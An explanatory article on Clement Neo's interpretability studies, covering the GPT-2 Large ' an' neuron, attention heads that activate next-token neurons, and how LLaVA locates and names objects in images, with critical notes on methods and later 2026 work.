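# Clement Neo's research on attention heads, next-token neurons and vision-language models

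## Clement Neo and the discovery of the " an" neuron

Clement Neo is a researcher in Singapore who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. In 2023 Joseph Miller and Neo published *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a study of one small component of a language model that promotes the word "an". It grew out of their winning entry in a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. By 2024 Neo was at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), and did the work for *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) during an internship at the ERA-Krueger AI Safety Lab. GovTech Singapore's *Building AI Responsibly Through Guardrails and Interpretability* (2025), the programme for an August 2025 meetup, lists Neo as a research engineer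 at the Singapore AI Safety Institute and a lab advisor at Apart Research. NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025), from that September, gives the most recent dated affiliation, as a researcher at the university's Digital Trust Centre and the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

The 2023 study is short and informal, but it applies most of the tools used in Neo's later papers to a problem that is easy to follow.

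### How a transformer predicts a word

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token often includes the space before a word, so " an" and "an" are different tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

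Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts out as the token's embedding: a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer of the model adds to it and nothing overwrites it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "picked" in a sentence about apple trees, a head can compute that the earlier position "apple" is relevant and copy some of what is stored there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. Multiplying the input weights with the residual stream entry by entry and summing the results gives their dot product, which measures how closely the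 stream matches what the neuron responds to. A fixed function converts that number into the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream, so it always adds a multiple of the same vector, and only the multiple varies from one text to the next.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token, called a logit. Each logit is again a dot product, between the final vector and a vector that stands for the token. A last step converts the logits into probabilities.

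### Observing an activation and changing it

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, most simply by recording them. One tool of this kind, the logit lens, applies the output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens score highest at that depth.

A well-known weakness of recording is that information can be present in a model without the model using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably decode many of its future outputs from its activations, even though the task requires no planning.

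The remedy is to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average over many inputs. For image tokens, Neo and colleagues used an average because it keeps the vectors at about the size the model normally handles. If the prediction gets worse, the component mattered for that input. A component may still matter even if the prediction doesn't get worse, because another component can sometimes make up for its loss.

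Activation patching uses two runs of a model, on prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different predictions. The researcher saves the activations from the "clean" run and copies one of them into the "corrupted" run. If this moves the prediction towards the clean answer, the activation carried information that contributed to the difference between the two predictions.

### Apples, lemons and neuron 892

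English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word. GPT-2 has to produce the article first, so something in the model must depend on a word it has not yet produced. Miller and Neo set out to find that part of the model.

They had trouble getting the model to predict " an". They gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered from 0. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a 64% probability as the next token. Without the pear sentence, the model favoured continuations such as "picked up".

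Miller and Neo found their first clue with the logit lens, by plotting the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer. Through the first 30 or so layers, the difference drifted towards " a", the more common article. After the MLP in layer 31, it jumped towards " an".

For the patching experiment they replaced "apple" with "lemon", which makes " a" the right answer, and copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference it restored:

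(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for " an", and 0 means it had no effect. Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so its score is weak evidence about articles in particular, and the pair focused on layer 31. Neurons within one MLP do not feed into each other, so the pair could patch them one at a time. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, compared with 49% for the entire MLP. The layer's thousands of other neurons therefore added nothing overall on this prompt.

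Half is a large share for one neuron out of more than 180,000 in the model, but the jump in the logit lens had made layer 31 look responsible for nearly everything. One explanation in the comments under the post is that a later MLP, perhaps in layer 33, still adds to " a" because most of its input comes from the lemon run, and a patch at layer 31 does not undo that.

The comparison also misses components that promote "a" and "an" equally. Both prompts call for an indefinite article, so such a component behaves the same way in both runs and scores close to zero, however much the prediction depends on it. Miller and Neo describe the neuron as "crucial" for predicting " an", but they restored it without removing it. Only an ablation could show whether GPT-2 Large would still predict " an" with neuron 892 switched off.

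They also checked whether the neuron behaves the same way on ordinary text. They ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code, through the model, grouped the positions by the neuron's activation, and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each group. The share rose with the activation, somewhat noisily, until " an" was always the top prediction. This test only observed the neuron and did not intervene on it, but the result makes it much less likely that the apple prompt was a fluke.

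In the same test, the token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but GPT-2 Large made it the top prediction only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo suspected that smaller models fall back on the more frequent " a". Neuron 892 is involved in predicting " an", which GPT-2 Large does rather badly, and the apple prompt is one of the minority of cases where the model succeeds.

### Congruence, and the trouble with " though"

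Neuron 892's weights show that it raises the logit of " an" directly. A neuron could instead make " an" more likely by lowering the logit of " a", or by writing something into the residual stream that a neuron in a later layer converts into " an".

Miller and Neo calculated the neuron's congruence with each token in the vocabulary, which is the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end, so congruence multiplied by activation is the amount the neuron adds directly to the token's logit, apart from a final rescaling. Neuron 892's congruence with " an" was far higher than its congruence with unrelated tokens such as " any" and " had", and well above any other neuron's congruence with " an".

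One commenter objected that the length of a neuron's output vector might be arbitrary, because a network can make up for small output weights with large input weights. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, would avoid the problem. Neo answered that the dot product is what reaches the logits, but agreed that the study had not really looked at the neuron's input weights and that a score including them might better measure how much a neuron matters.

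If congruence identifies a neuron's token, it can also be used to search for such neurons without a prompt. Miller and Neo first tried this by finding the most congruent neuron for each token and measuring how much more congruent it was than the runner-up. This picked out neuron 1921 in layer 28 for " though", but the plot of its activation against how often the model predicted " though" was much messier than the one for " an".

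The reason was that the neuron also promotes " however". The plot counted a miss whenever the neuron fired and " however" was the top prediction. The search had ruled out any other neuron being as closely tied to " though", but not this neuron being tied to other tokens as well. Neuron 892 has a milder version of the same problem, since it is also congruent with "An", " An" and "an". Miller and Neo were not sure why its plot was cleaner, but guessed that the capitalised forms are too rare to affect it much.

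Their second search looked for pairs with what they called mutually exclusive congruence, where the neuron is the most congruent one for its token and the token is the most congruent one for its neuron. They ranked these pairs by multiplying the neuron's lead over rival neurons by the token's lead over rival tokens. Neuron 4142 in layer 33, paired with "i", ranked first. In all five of the top pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model's prediction of its token.

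The five pairs came from the very top of a ranking, though, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron. Miller and Neo asked whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts its token, and answered "We don't know." Several weaker neurons could together predict the same token, or attention heads could do it without any neuron, and a later layer could cancel the neuron's output.

### Stephen Casper's question

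The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much informal AI safety research is first shared. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, asked how the pair had chosen "a" versus "an". Casper wrote that it was a convenient thing to probe for and might be the product of "p-hacking over a set of similar simple tasks", meaning that they might have tried many small behaviours and written up the one that gave a clear result.

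Neo replied that the prompt followed the style of *Interpretability in the Wild*, an earlier study of GPT-2 Small. In that style, changing one word of the prompt switches the model between two known answers, so a researcher can measure how much each component affects the choice. Neo added that patching could show only the neuron's significance "in this particular prompt", which was the reason for also testing it on a large dataset and examining its output weights.

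Casper clarified the question, asking why they had studied "a" versus "an" rather than, say, "this" versus "that". Miller probably wrote the second reply, since it does not appear among Neo's comments on the site. According to the reply, there had not been much reason for the choice. It was the first thing they investigated, they were excited to see that a single neuron was responsible, and the project had started in a 48-hour hackathon.

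If the indefinite article really was the first behaviour they tried, they did not select it after a series of failures, which answers the charge of p-hacking. But that does not make the finding typical, because they still had to change models and search for a prompt before the effect appeared. The messier " though" result is probably a better guide to what the next neuron will look like.

### What the study did not ask

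Miller and Neo found what neuron 892 outputs but did not determine what makes it fire. They said early on that they would mostly ignore attention. Their patching plots suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" around layer 26, but they did not trace a path from there to the neuron.

When a commenter asked which parts of the model feed neurons like this one, the reply said the researchers had briefly checked how well the residual stream matched the neuron's input weights after each layer. The match began to build around layer 16, but no single layer stood out, which was partly why they had not investigated further. The check also showed that the neuron's input weights resemble the " an" token, so the neuron responds when the residual stream already points somewhat towards " an" and pushes it further in that direction. The reply called it at least partly a "signal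 boosting" neuron. On that reading, much of the choice of "an" for an apple happens earlier in the model, and neuron 892 strengthens it.

Hanna and Ameisen have since explained part of how newer models choose between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun, "accountant", that is not in the prompt. They broke the MLPs' activity into features, patterns that tend to stand for one concept each, and found that features for "accountant" were already active before the article. These activate other features that promote "a" or "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at predicting "an", and boosting the features to five times their usual strength made the models much better at it. The effect shrank when the researchers froze everything between the noun features and the output,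 so much of it must pass through the intermediate features. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always answered "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model answered "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

That fits GPT-2 Large's tendency to miss " an", but it does not establish what activates neuron 892. Qwen-3 is a different family of models, and the GPT-2 prompt already contains the word "apple", which an attention head could retrieve. Neo returned to GPT-2 with that possibility in mind. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) called units like neuron 892 "next-token neurons" and looked for the attention heads that activate them.

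## How attention heads activate neurons that predict a word

An attention head outputs a vector that often resembles no particular word, so it is hard to tell what the head is for. A next-token neuron is easier to interpret because its output weights show which token it promotes. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo and colleagues used these neurons to study attention heads. If a head strongly activates the "go" neuron, it is helping to predict "go", and the prompts where this happens may show what the head responds to.

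Neo and colleagues concluded that some heads respond to a context by activating a later neuron that promotes a fitting word, even if that word has not yet appeared in the text. The heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* described in GPT-2 Small copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and this simpler mechanism cannot explain how a model predicts a new word.

### From 10,000 prompts to an explanation

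Neo and colleagues first chose neurons by scoring each one in GPT-2 Large by its highest congruence with any token, which is the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding. The best-scoring neurons were mostly in the late layers, so the researchers took the top 40 from each of the last five layers, 200 in all. This score does not penalise a neuron for promoting several words, so the problem with " though" and " however" in the 2023 study could recur.

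They then ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation, and threw out any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. For example, they cut a news article about a new ballpark in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and", after which the "go" neuron fires.

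Next, they measured how much each head activates the neuron on each prompt:

head attribution score = head output · neuron input weights

Heads in layers after the neuron's get a score of zero because they run too late to affect it. A head counts as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. Because this threshold is relative, an active head may still supply only a small part of the neuron's input, which also includes the token's embedding and the output of earlier MLPs.

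For the fourth step, they kept only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, since a head that is always or never active has no difference between prompts to explain. They gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and asked it what made the head active. The idea came from a 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain single neurons.

Finally, they tested each explanation on 10 new prompts, chosen in the same way from a separate part of the Pile. They gave GPT-4 only the explanation and one prompt at a time, and asked whether the head would be active. They then compared its answers with the attribution scores to calculate the head explanation score.

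### "As early as" and "such as"

One head activates the "as" neuron in "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not in "other kinds of work, such as" or "whatever he wants so long as". According to GPT-4, the head responds to phrases about an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with some speed or level. Neo and colleagues instead describe a grammatical pattern, "as" followed by an adjective and another "as". A phrase like "as honest as" fits the grammatical pattern but is not about a time, range or level. None of the four prompts contains such a phrase, so they don't show which description is more accurate.

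A more serious problem with the example is that both active prompts contain an earlier "as", and neither inactive prompt does. A head that only copied the earlier "as" would produce the same pattern, so the example is poor evidence that some heads help predict a new word.

Other examples are better because the context doesn't usually contain the predicted word. Two heads activate the "number" neuron in different contexts, one in rankings such as "number one" and the other with identification numbers, as in "mobile number" and "passport number". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the first head must respond to something before "number", not to the "one" that follows. In GPT-2 Medium, one head activates a "day" neuron in phrases about hopes for the future, such as "it may one day", while another activates the same neuron in "modern-day" and "present-day". A head in GPT-2 Small activates a "then"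 neuron after the condition of an "if" statement in shell scripts. The "number" and "day" examples also suggest that a model can reuse one neuron wherever its word is needed, while different heads recognise the different contexts.

### How well the explanations predict

The mean head explanation score was 0.571 when GPT-4 saw 10 prompts per neuron, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Neo and colleagues chose 20, though the differences are too small to matter much. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the average explanation was only slightly better than chance.

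Even that margin depends on how they calculated the score. They describe it as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which are the shares of active and inactive prompts that GPT-4 identifies correctly. The printed formula is different:

½ × [TP ÷ (TP + FP) + TN ÷ (TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The formula averages the share of GPT-4's "yes" answers that are right and the share of its "no" answers that are right. Statisticians call these the positive and negative predictive values.

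Suppose that a head is active on five of the 10 test prompts, and GPT-4 answers "yes" to one of those five and "no" to everything else. Its single "yes" is right and so are five of its nine "no" answers, so the printed formula gives (1 + 5/9) ÷ 2, or 0.78. The rates named in the text are 0.2, because GPT-4 found only one of the five active prompts, and 1, because it answered "no" to all five inactive ones. They average 0.60. The printed formula gives a score further from 0.5 than the average of those rates when GPT-4's answers are split more unevenly between "yes" and "no" than the prompts are between active and inactive, and closer to 0.5 when the answers are split more evenly than the prompts.

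They probably calculated the score with the formula. When GPT-4 put every prompt in one class, they used only the half of the score that was still defined. Predictive values need such a rule because one of them is undefined in that case. A true positive or true negative rate is undefined only if all the test prompts really belong to one class, and they had already removed those cases. The rule also weakens 0.5 as a baseline. If seven of the 10 prompts are active and GPT-4 answers "yes" to all 10, it scores 0.7 without distinguishing active prompts from inactive ones.

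Ten test prompts are also very few for judging a single head. Guessing by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, so among many heads with useless explanations, a few would look well explained.

To check whether next-token neurons were special, Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the same five layers. The skew of the scores, a measure of lopsidedness, was −0.13 for the next-token neurons, meaning more scores bunched towards the high end, and +0.23 for the random ones. They found the same skew towards high scores in GPT-2 Small and Medium and in two models from another family, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B, and took this to mean that the explanations were better than chance. That doesn't follow, because skew is relative to a distribution's own mean. Scores with a mean of exactly 0.5 could still have a negative skew.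 The mean score for the random neurons would be a better comparison, but the text does not give it.

GPT-4 did worst on heads that were active only when a phrase was repeated, as in a prompt that contains "How many minutes are there" twice. These resemble induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever came next. GPT-4 wrote that such a head was active in "a more complex context", or pointed to the length of the prompts. The prompts were longer, but probably because the truncation had to keep both copies of the phrase. GPT-4 is good at noticing words or meanings that several prompts share, but each of these prompts repeated a different phrase. So some of the low scores reflect GPT-4's limits and are weak evidence about whether the head has a clear function.

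### Switching the heads off

The attribution score is calculated from recorded activations, so Neo and colleagues also ablated the heads, setting one head's output to zero and measuring how far the probability of the neuron's token fell. The probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, gave p-values of 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 Small, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ for Medium and 2.09 × 10⁻²³ for Large.

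These p-values make it very unlikely that the difference is due to chance, even if they are somewhat too small because many measurements share a neuron or a prompt. They do not measure how much the heads matter, and the p-value for GPT-2 Large is the smallest partly because the researchers studied more neurons in that model. The drops in probability were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because similar heads are active in the same contexts, or because backup heads take over when one is missing. It is also possible that most of these heads never contributed much.

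The experiment also does not isolate the head's effect through the neuron. Zeroing a head removes everything it does, including anything it adds directly to the token's logit or sends through other neurons. A more precise test would remove the head's output only from that neuron's input.

### What the attribution score leaves out

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the residual stream before each MLP, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Neo and colleagues do not mention this step. The division does not affect which heads count as "active", since it changes every head's score on a prompt by the same proportion and the threshold is relative. The learned factors could change which heads stand out, unless the researchers had already multiplied them into the neuron's input weights. In *Tracing Attention Computation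 Through Feature Interactions*, an Anthropic study that relies on similar dot products, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tell readers to adjust their vectors for normalisation first.

The formula also fits Pythia less well than GPT-2. In GPT-2, the heads in a layer write to the residual stream before that layer's MLP reads it, so the formula correctly counts heads in the neuron's own layer. Pythia runs a layer's heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so a head cannot affect a neuron in its own layer. The printed formula still gives such a head a score, and the paper includes no separate rule for Pythia. The published examples seem unaffected. If the head numbers run consecutively from the first layer, as they appear to, all eight Pythia heads listed are in earlier layers than their neurons.

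That numbering would put some of the heads in the first layer, where their only input is the embeddings of individual tokens. One of them activates an "about" neuron in phrases like "very little is known about", and GPT-4's explanation was that it responds to the expression of a gap in knowledge. A first-layer head could respond to "little" or "known", but its input contains nothing as abstract as a gap in knowledge. An explanation can predict a head's activity quite well and still make the mechanism sound more abstract than it is.

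### The interpretability illusion

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The examples that most activated a neuron could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Neo and colleagues say their study may avoid this because next-token neurons should promote the same token in any context, and because the Pile combines many kinds of text. They checked 50 sets of prompts, and every set drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, most often four.

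The second reason is stronger because GPT-4 had to explain the heads, and a neuron's fixed output is a poor guide to when a head is active. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers presented HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They noted that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets. The study only looked at prompts on which the "as" neuron fired most strongly, and the "as" head may do other things when that neuron is inactive.

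Neo and colleagues list that as a limitation. They also note that they used only a small number of short prompts and studied only neurons that predict whole words. They asked GPT-4 for explanations without first showing it worked examples, partly to save money.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues set out to explain why a head attends to one earlier word and ignores another. Head attribution does not explain this, because it measures only what the head sends to a neuron. A head computes how much to attend to an earlier position by comparing the residual stream at the current position (the query side) with the stream at the earlier one (the key side). The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into features, to write each stream as a sum of features. The attention score then becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of features,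 and the largest terms show why the head attends to that position.

They also calculated how much each head contributes to the link between one feature and a later one. This calculation is similar to the head attribution score, but it uses a feature in place of the neuron and measures separately what the head carried from each earlier position.

Their first example is a repeated phrase, the kind GPT-4 failed on. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attend to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

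They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate. That makes backup heads a more plausible explanation for the small effects in GPT-2, although the evidence comes from a different and much larger model.

In an example closer to the claim about new words, Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", which is not in the prompt. A limited set of heads links the "small" features to the "large" ones, and features for "opposite" on the query side help direct their attention. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model output synonyms of "small" instead. Unlike the GPT-2 ablations, this changed the specific part of the context that the heads were supposed to use.

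### Are neurons the right unit?

Kamath and colleagues used learned features because many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons. A single neuron often fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The OpenAI project that inspired the GPT-4 explanations found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Next-token neurons seemed to be among the few that were easy to interpret.

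Several groups reopened the question in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the earlier pessimism on weak tools and older model designs.

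*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports that written descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire. This test was much easier than the one behind the 0.575 score in the GPT-2 study, because it compared text that activates the neuron with random text. In the GPT-2 study, every test prompt strongly activated the same neuron, and GPT-4 had to work out which ones also activated a particular head.

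The finding most relevant to next-token neurons comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the Gospel of John. Much like the "number" neuron in GPT-2 Large, it promotes the same word for inputs that look unrelated.

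Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, thinks this optimism goes too far. Heimersheim agrees that neurons may have clearer meanings than people thought, but expects much of a model's computation to be spread across many neurons, because models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition only in the residual stream. Superposition there would still affect head attribution, because a head's output could overlap slightly with a neuron's input weights for no meaningful reason.

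Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron is also difficult because so many neurons are involved, even if each has a clear meaning. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons per token each model must keep for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

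Heimersheim also worries that the examples that activate a neuron most give "a plausible but incomplete story". The GPT-2 study used only such examples. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their Qwen model have most of their influence at strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, so leaving out weaker activations would matter less if GPT-2 works the same way. But the study's 20 prompts out of 10,000 are only the top 0.2%, so it left much of even that range unexamined.

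## How vision-language models locate, name and count objects

The GPT-2 studies traced how a model uses earlier words to predict the next one. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues investigated how a model uses what is in a picture when it produces a word. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. They mainly studied LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM with about 7 billion parameters, more than 95% of which belong to an ordinary language model.

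### From an image to 576 visual tokens

LLaVA crops an image to a square, resizes it and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. An image encoder, CLIP, turns each of the 576 patches into a vector. Inside the encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch, so a patch's vector may also carry information about the rest of the image. A small network, the adapter, then converts each vector into a visual token, a vector that the language model can take as input. The visual tokens come before the question's tokens, and the language model processes them like any other tokens, with a residual stream at each position.

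Visual tokens do not correspond to entries in the vocabulary, and decoding them as words at the input gives nothing meaningful. LLaVA's training also did not include predicting the next visual token. It was therefore unclear whether methods built for text models would work on visual tokens.

Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda had earlier found that in an image classifier, the vectors for the patches showing an object tend to align with that object's class. But Timothée Darcet and colleagues had found that some background patches, called register tokens, have unusually large vectors and seem to store information about the whole image. If LLaVA relied mostly on register tokens, the patches showing an object might matter little.

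### Removing the tokens that cover an object

Neo and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection, choosing those with a small object, no second object of the same kind and fewer than four labelled objects in total. They then covered the object with noise and kept the picture only if LLaVA identified the object in the original but not in the noisy version. This left 4,318 images.

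They replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token and counted how many correct answers became wrong. In one test LLaVA had to describe the image, and in another say whether the object was there. For the third, they wrote questions about 100 images, such as "What is on the bed?", and started LLaVA's answer with "It is a". The table shows the share of LLaVA 1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

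| Visual tokens removed | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.33% | 15.38% | 33.33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.79% | 51.28% | 86.67% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.92% | 64.10% | 92.22% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.13% | 0.00% | 3.33% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 48.72% | 35.90% | 50.00% |
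| Random | 40 | 2.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Neo and colleagues used integrated gradients, a standard method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, to find the tokens that contributed most to the answer "Yes". Removing 40 of these tokens hurt performance less than removing the object's tokens and their neighbours, even in the yes/no test, which the ranking was designed for. Removing the register tokens had almost no effect, so LLaVA does not need them to identify a small object.

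According to the abstract, accuracy drops by "over 70%" when object tokens are removed. For LLaVA 1.5, this is true only of the descriptions and the open questions, and only if the neighbouring tokens are removed too. Removing the object's own tokens alone eliminates at most a third of the correct answers. The encoder may have spread information about the object into nearby patches, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of removing more tokens. In LLaVA-Phi, a related model, removing the object and adjacent tokens eliminated more than 80% of the correct answers in all three tests.

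The description and yes/no percentages for LLaVA 1.5 also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. They are all multiples of 1/39, such as 71.79% (28/39) and 51.28% (20/39), except those for random tokens, which are multiples of 1/41. This pattern would be very unlikely with thousands of images. If the sample was 39 images, the yes/no comparison between the object's region and the gradient baseline is 20 images against 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes/no percentages for LLaVA-Phi fit a sample of 488, and the same comparison there is 86.48% against 26.64%.

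The image filter discards every picture in which LLaVA could guess the object from its surroundings, so the percentages do not measure how much LLaVA relies on an object's region in ordinary photographs, where a nearby keyboard often makes a mouse easy to guess. The filter does not make the result circular, because the encoder could still have moved the object's information to other positions.

It also removes objects that LLaVA cannot name in the first place. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied rare objects in driving scenes, such as a bollard that LLaVA mistook for a traffic light. They trained a small module to add information about object classes to the visual tokens and left the language model unchanged. LLaVA's score rose from 46.5 to 70.2 out of 100. The visual tokens at a rare object's location may therefore contain too little information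 for LLaVA to identify it.

### Later tests of naming and locating

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and on a newer model, InternVL-3.5. Each model was asked to list everything in the image, and the test covered 2,248 labelled objects. Removing only the object's tokens cut the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's accuracy from 58.10% to 19.44%. Removing the same number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients cut it to 43.95%, and removing the same number at random cut it to 56.58%. Removing register tokens again made little difference in any of the models. These results are much better evidence than the original figures for LLaVA 1.5. The objects were also larger than in the original experiment, covering about 8% of the tokens rather than 2%, which may be why removing the neighbouring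 tokens mattered less.

They also asked the models to draw a box around the object. When they copied some of the object's tokens into the positions around it, the predicted boxes grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object's outline barely changed LLaVA's box accuracy, from 35.34% to 35.30%, so LLaVA seems to draw the box around the object's tokens however they are arranged. InternVL depends more on the arrangement, since the same shuffle cut its accuracy from 72.64% to 37.70%.

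Shuffling all the image tokens ruined the bounding boxes, but both models could still name objects, and LLaVA got slightly better at it. A VLM can apparently recognise an object from its shuffled patches, but it needs their positions to locate the object.

### Reading visual tokens as words

Neo and colleagues next applied the logit lens to the visual tokens. In the middle and late layers, many of these tokens decoded to words describing their image patch. On a patterned sweater, they found "swe" and "diam", presumably the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond". This was surprising because LLaVA is not trained to predict words at those positions.

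They measured the effect on 170 images with much larger objects. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to the correct class. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a model from another family, they report that 6.5% of the visual tokens decoded to the correct class, at layer 25.1 of 29. Picking the best layer separately for each image somewhat inflates these figures. On the other hand, "diam" on a sweater counts as a miss, although it describes the patch correctly.

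The logit lens can also miss information that another method finds. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors that the language model produces for words in context, taken from nearly three million image captions. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the closest words fitted the image. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, it judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with their method and 24% with the logit lens. The 24% is not comparable with Neo's 23.7%, because GPT-5 accepted a match with any of five words, including words for things elsewhere in the image.

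Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens in the earliest layers most resemble text from the middle layers. This suggests a different reading of the LLaVA result, in which visual tokens may be close to language from the start and only later take a form that the logit lens can decode. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Image patches in late layers often decoded to a comma, "a" or "in", but once the researchers removed a component common to text, the same patches decoded to words like "bench" and "refrigerator".

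In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested what such internal signals do. They trained networks to imitate each MLP in Gemma-3-4B using features that are easier to interpret. Features that combine an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only around layer 20 of 34, which fits the late layers in Neo's study. When the researchers suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's output changed to Earth-related words. This is stronger evidence than a decoded word, but it comes from a single model, and people had to label and group the features by hand.

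### How the object reaches the answer

In the last LLaVA experiment, Neo and colleagues blocked the final token, where LLaVA produces its answer, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours, usually in ten layers at a time. They tested this attention blocking on the 100 open questions and scaled accuracy so that the unblocked model scored 1.00.

Blocking the object's tokens in the first ten layers had no effect. Blocking them in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 0.82, the largest drop for any group of layers, and blocking them in all layers reduced it to 0.67. When Neo and colleagues blocked the rest of the image instead, the early layers had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to 0.88. They concluded that LLaVA extracts information about the object directly from its tokens in the middle to late layers.

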